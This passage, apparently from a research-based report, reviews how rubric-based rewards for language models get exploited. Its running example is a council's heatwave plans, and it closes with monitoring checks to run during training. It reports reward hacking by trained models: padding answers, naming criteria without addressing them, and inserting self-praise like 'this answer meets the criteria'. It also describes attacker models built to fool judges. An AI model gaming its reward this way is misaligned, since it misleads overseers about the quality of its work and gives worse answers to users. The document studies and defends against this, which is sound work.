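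Using a better judge did not fix the rubric's problems. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubric, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On scales of 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded the presence of something, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this imbalance is the cause, but they did not test this by training a model on a rebalanced rubric.

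### Attacking a rubric before anyone trains on it

Roy and colleagues designed PReMISE to find such weaknesses in advance. It applies four audits to a rubric and its judge:

| Audit | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Structure | Whether each criterion covers one behaviour, avoids contradicting itself, can be judged from the material supplied, describes high and low scores concretely, and has a clear scope |
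| Reliability | Whether three judges agree, and whether verdicts survive reruns and paraphrases |
| Fit with human preferences | Whether the criteria apply to the prompts, measure distinct qualities, and help a judge predict which answer people chose |
| Resistance to exploitation | How often an answer gets a high score while defeating the criterion's purpose |

For the last audit, an attacker model writes 500 answers per criterion, each meant to satisfy the criterion's wording but not its purpose. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 10. A separate verifier, which sees neither the judge's score nor the attacker's strategy, then decides whether each answer that scored 7 or more is genuine or an exploit. The attack succeeds if the verifier calls the answer an exploit.

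Roy and colleagues audited rubrics from five existing methods and their own, averaging over four sets of human preferences:

| Source of the rubric | Krippendorff's alpha between judges | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33.0% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 51.7% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.53 | 46.4% |
| AutoRule | 0.51 | 50.2% |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 43.9% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 29.7% |

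High agreement doesn't make a rubric hard to exploit, since three judges can all accept "the town will check on old people" as a plan for home visits. The contrast is sharpest on one of the four sets, where AgentEval and Inverse CAI both had an alpha of about 0.81, but attacks succeeded 29.5% of the time against one and 68.7% against the other.

A bad rubric can also have a low attack rate, because a criterion that rarely gives a high score is hard to exploit but useless. Auto-Rubric resisted attacks best, but on the set where Roy and colleagues measured it, its criteria applied to only 3% of prompts on average. The attack rates are also approximate, because a majority of three human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits that the verifier reported.

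PReMISE then repairs weak criteria. A model proposes edits, such as stating when a criterion applies, naming what earns no credit, capping the score or splitting the criterion. PReMISE keeps an edit only if it reduces successful attacks and doesn't lower agreement between judges by more than a set limit. These repairs cut the attack success rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement (alpha) fell from 0.531 to 0.519. Without the limit on lost agreement, the success rate fell to 29.9% and alpha to 0.488.

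A different repair keeps only the criteria on which the answers people prefer usually score higher. It raised the judges' accuracy at predicting preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%, but attacks still succeeded 43.2% of the time. The edited rubric, by contrast, predicted preferences no better than the original. Roy and colleagues did not train a model on any of these rubrics, so it isn't known whether a 36% attack success rate is low enough for a rubric to withstand training.

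### Splitting, filtering and weighting the criteria

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested their rubrics in training. In their method, a model first reads the request and eight sample answers, then proposes criteria. If more than two answers satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. A filter discards criteria that overlap with others or that favour a weak model's answer over a strong model's. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals, typically with about 20 criteria.

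The last step gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts tend to move together:

weights = C^(−1/2) × 1

Here C is the covariance matrix of the criteria's verdicts, and 1 is a column of ones. Suppose three criteria each have a variance of 1, two of them have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is independent. The correlated two get a weight of 0.75 each and the third gets 1, so the pair counts 1.5 times as much as the third instead of twice as much.

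The table shows how often GPT-4o picked the right answer from a pair. JudgeBench has 350 difficult pairs, and PPE has 10,200 pairs with human preferences.

| Rubric given to GPT-4o | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written with sample answers in view | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
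| Split and filtered, adjusted for correlation | 73.3% | 73.7% |

A rubric that a model wrote without seeing any answers was worse than no rubric. The sample answers also have to be good. When all of them came from GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o and Gemini, the best JudgeBench result fell to 62.3%.

During training, the reward for Qwen3-4B rose by about 150% to 160%, compared with 10% to 20% under two other methods of generating rubrics. This is weak evidence of improvement, since reward also rises when a model exploits the rubric. The results on the hardest part of HealthBench are better evidence. Completeness rose by 12.5 points there and accuracy by 5.5, whereas in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues the model's answers became more complete but contained more errors.

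The council should apply two of these steps with care. Plans that offer cooled rooms may usually offer transport too, but the town needs both, so neither should count for less because they are correlated. The filter also relies on the stronger model's answer being better on every criterion, so it could remove a criterion that rewards brevity, one of the few defences against padding.

### One overall rating or a sum of verdicts

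How the verdicts are combined into a reward also matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions several times, using the same criteria but varying how the verdicts were combined. Another model then graded the answers on coverage, using criteria like those in training, and on appropriateness, using physicians' criteria that were not used in training.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
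|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of separate verdicts | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups of criteria, each counting only if all its criteria hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

When the reward is the sum of the item scores, a model can make up for missing a hard item by satisfying easy ones. In a test before training, naming an item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. In the weighted heatwave list, checks on older people living alone are worth 3 points. A model that omits them can make up the 3 points with one easy sentence each on drinking water, school rules and a review.

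Both alternatives to the sum did better on both measures, but appropriateness still fell well below its level before training. In science, the alternatives recovered at most 3.2 points. A sum of separate scores can still be the right choice for grading human-written plans, because their writers don't practise against the formula thousands of times.

Training on an overall rating can also lead a model to pad its answers. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used only overall ratings in *Judging the Judges*, and with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the average answer grew from 1,610 to 3,869 characters. A length penalty reduced the average to 1,815 characters without lowering the answers' score on medical questions.

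The choice of judge mattered too. Models trained with the same rubric but five different judges scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 before training. Averaging two judges' ratings gave 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 from using each judge alone. When Liu and colleagues also ignored answers on which the two ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale, the score rose to 0.347. On a smaller test set, the score depended heavily on this threshold. Thresholds of 25%, 30% and 35% gave 0.301, 0.330 and 0.273, compared with 0.314 with no filter. The 35% threshold removed only 2% of the answers, so random differences between training runs may explain much of the variation.

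The disagreements mostly came from GPT-4o-mini's leniency. In four later runs, the filter removed about a quarter of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of them. One answer said that doctors could override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, although an essential criterion required the opposite. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Removing such an answer keeps the inflated rating out of training, but it also discards the justified low one. The company should read some of the disputed plans before filtering them, because stricter rubric wording or a different judge may work better than the filter.

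### What each kind of criterion invites

**Rewarding coverage encourages padding.** In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on the weighted sum made answers four times as long. To the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the reply must not bury the referral to a doctor. Halving the length limit barely helped, so a word limit on heatwave plans isn't enough. The council could give credit for warnings, cooled rooms and home checks only if all three are present and the staff instructions come first.

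**Rewarding feasibility encourages confident assurances, but this is an inference**, since none of these experiments rewarded feasibility alone and tracked such assurances. The nearest evidence is from *OPD Before RL*, in which Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on science questions. One model first imitated answers written to fit the rubric and then trained on the rubric score. By step 600, a search for typical phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers for claims such as "this answer meets the criteria". When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with an instruction to give no credit for such claims, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A model with a different first stage had only 1.7% of its answers flagged, so the habit isn't inevitable.

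In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave a model a bonus for self-praise during training. The model then scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 when trained without the bonus and 42.8 before training.

A heatwave plan could similarly state that "all visits fit within the available staff". The judge already has to do the calculation itself, and the rubric should also tell it to ignore the plan's claims about feasibility. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaAnchor*, also tie coverage to feasibility when they train models to write research plans. A checklist item counts only if the plan violates no general guideline on specificity, soundness or feasibility, which works only if the judge notices violations.

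**Consistency invites saying less, which is also an inference.** Most rubrics in these experiments rewarded additions so heavily that the models had little reason to be brief. But the one-sentence heatwave plan shows the incentive, and it applies to feasibility as well, since a plan without measures can't exceed the budget. The council can make credit for both depend on coverage:

total = 0.4 × coverage + (coverage / 10) × (0.8 × feasibility + 0.4 × consistency)

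The one-sentence plan now scores 1.0 and plan C scores 5.3, still ahead of plan A, which stays capped at 4. But in an otherwise perfect plan, the repair also raises what each extra point of coverage adds to the score from 0.4 to 1.0, so a bare mention gains more than before. The formula is safe only if the coverage items specify what fails.

If every plan in a group reaches the cap, they all score 4 and the model learns nothing from that group. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all the criteria into a single all-or-nothing score, about two thirds of the groups of answers had identical rewards.

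### Checks to run during training

Before training starts, the company should repeat the council's tests with an empty document and with bare mentions. It should also score the one-sentence plan and check that deleting the home checks from a good plan lowers the reward sharply. During training, it can run these checks on towns that the model hasn't trained on:

| Check | How to run it | Warning sign |
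|---|---|---|
| Fresh human grading | Every few hundred steps, people compare about 50 new plans with plans from the untrained model, without knowing which is which | The reward rises but people's preference for the new plans doesn't |
| Held-out criteria | Keep some expert criteria out of the reward and score them separately | Training criteria improve while held-out ones get worse |
| A second judge | Every 20 steps or so, a stronger model from another company grades a sample | The two judges' scores move apart |
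| Comparison without the rubric | The second judge picks the better plan overall | It prefers the old plans, although the rubric favours the new ones |
| Simple counts | Track length, number of measures, and phrases such as "fully feasible" | A steady rise or fall with no gain in human grades |

The human check matters most, because language models did the reference grading in most of these experiments and may make the same mistakes as the training judge. With 50 pairs, the margin of error is about ±14 percentage points, so the company should look for a trend over several rounds. People should give an overall preference before they see the rubric, or they may reward the same padding. Held-out criteria become less reliable with use, as the council's unseen plans do, so the company needs new ones for the final test if it has used the old ones to choose between versions of the model.

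The checks have to continue late into training. When Wang, Hao and colleagues rewarded particular words in an instruction-following task, the model began to exploit the bonus around step 116, but self-praise took until about step 478. If the scores diverge, the company should go back to the last version that people preferred and repair the rubric before continuing training.

Yang and colleagues also tried to delay the problem by leaving a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step. On science questions, the stronger judge's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria left out, compared with 21.5 points when the model trained on all of them.
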